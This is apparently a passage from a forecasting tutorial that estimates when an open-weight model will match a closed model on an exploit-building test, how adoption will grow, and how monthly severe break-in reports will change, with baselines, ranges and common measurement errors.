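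If the replication lag is 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model will equal the closed model between 1 July and 1 October 2027. "Equal" here means scoring within two points of the closed model's launch score on a named test of exploit-building; long attacks would need a separate prediction. Because the range is based on a few past models, the date could fall outside it, so the forecaster gives that period a probability of 80%, spread evenly, with 5% before it and 15% after. The median date is 21 August. There is a 59% chance that the open-weight model arrives before the September opening and makes the capability public first.

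The misuse indicator is the number of severe break-ins reported each month by a fixed panel of ten incident-response firms. It averaged 40 over the previous six months and has been growing by 2% a month. If that growth continues, it will average 52 from December 2027 to February 2028. The forecaster expects the new model and an open-weight model that matches it to add 10%, raising the average to 57. The range runs from 43, if the two models add nothing and the three months are quiet, to 78, if they add 30% and the months are busy. To allow for break-ins that come in clusters, both ends are calculated with three times the variance of independent events.

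| Prediction | Forecast | 80% range | Simple baseline | Baseline is closer if the result is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using the model in the first week | 13,000 | 10,000–16,000 | 9,000 (the previous model's first week) | Below 11,000 |
| Organisations using it on 1 March 2028 | 37,000 | 15,000–77,000 | 28,000 (the previous model after 26 weeks) | Below 32,500 |
| Date of an open-weight equal | 21 August 2027 | 1 July–1 October | 22 July (GLM-5.3's lag of 4.7 months on exploits) | Before 6 August |
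| Severe break-ins a month, December–February | 57 | 43–78 | 40 (no change) | Below 48.5 |

The baselines for use compare models at the same age. Lambert and Brand likewise base their download targets on the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same number of days after release. They avoid the average because one very popular model can raise it about tenfold relative to the median.

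An outcome outside its range counts against the forecast, though one miss would not be surprising. If the four results are independent and the ranges are right, there is a 59% chance of at least one miss, 18% of at least two and 3% of at least three. But the two measures of use are related, so missing both is more likely than it would be if they were independent.

The forecaster can make some checks earlier. In late August, the developer can ask the organisations that joined the waiting list whether they still want access. About 54% should say yes. If only a quarter do, the first-week forecast is much too high. After the restrictions are lifted, the number of users should grow by about 1,000 a week at first. If the number falls for four weeks in a row, the forecaster should switch to a model that allows for fading curiosity. The forecaster also has to state in advance whether users of a successor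 count, since the developer may release one before March.

A straight line that starts at 13,000 and rises by 1,000 a week reaches 39,000 after 26 weeks, close to the model's 37,000. The equations therefore add little to the central forecast, but they make the assumptions explicit, so forecasters can trace a wrong result to the size of the market, the waiting list or the rate at which users leave.

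For break-ins, an average of 52 would be closer to the forecast than to the no-change baseline, but it would not be enough to show that the new models had an effect, because the existing trend also predicts 52 without one.

### Common errors

Fitting one curve across the lifting date is a mistake here, as it was in the earlier Bass example. The number of organisations using the model rises from 500 to 13,000 in a week, so the forecaster should estimate that jump separately and use only data from after it to estimate the weekly growth rate.

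Counting each download as a user can make a small model look far more important than it is. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. If a small model has 5 million downloads and a large one has 200,000, that 25-fold gap is normal for their sizes and doesn't show that the small one has 25 times as many users.

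Another mistake is to treat more reports as more harm. If two similar firms joined the panel of ten, the monthly count of reported break-ins would rise from 40 to 48 with no more attacks. The count could also rise if the firms began to call milder cases severe. The forecaster should therefore fix the list of firms and the definition of a severe break-in before the first count.
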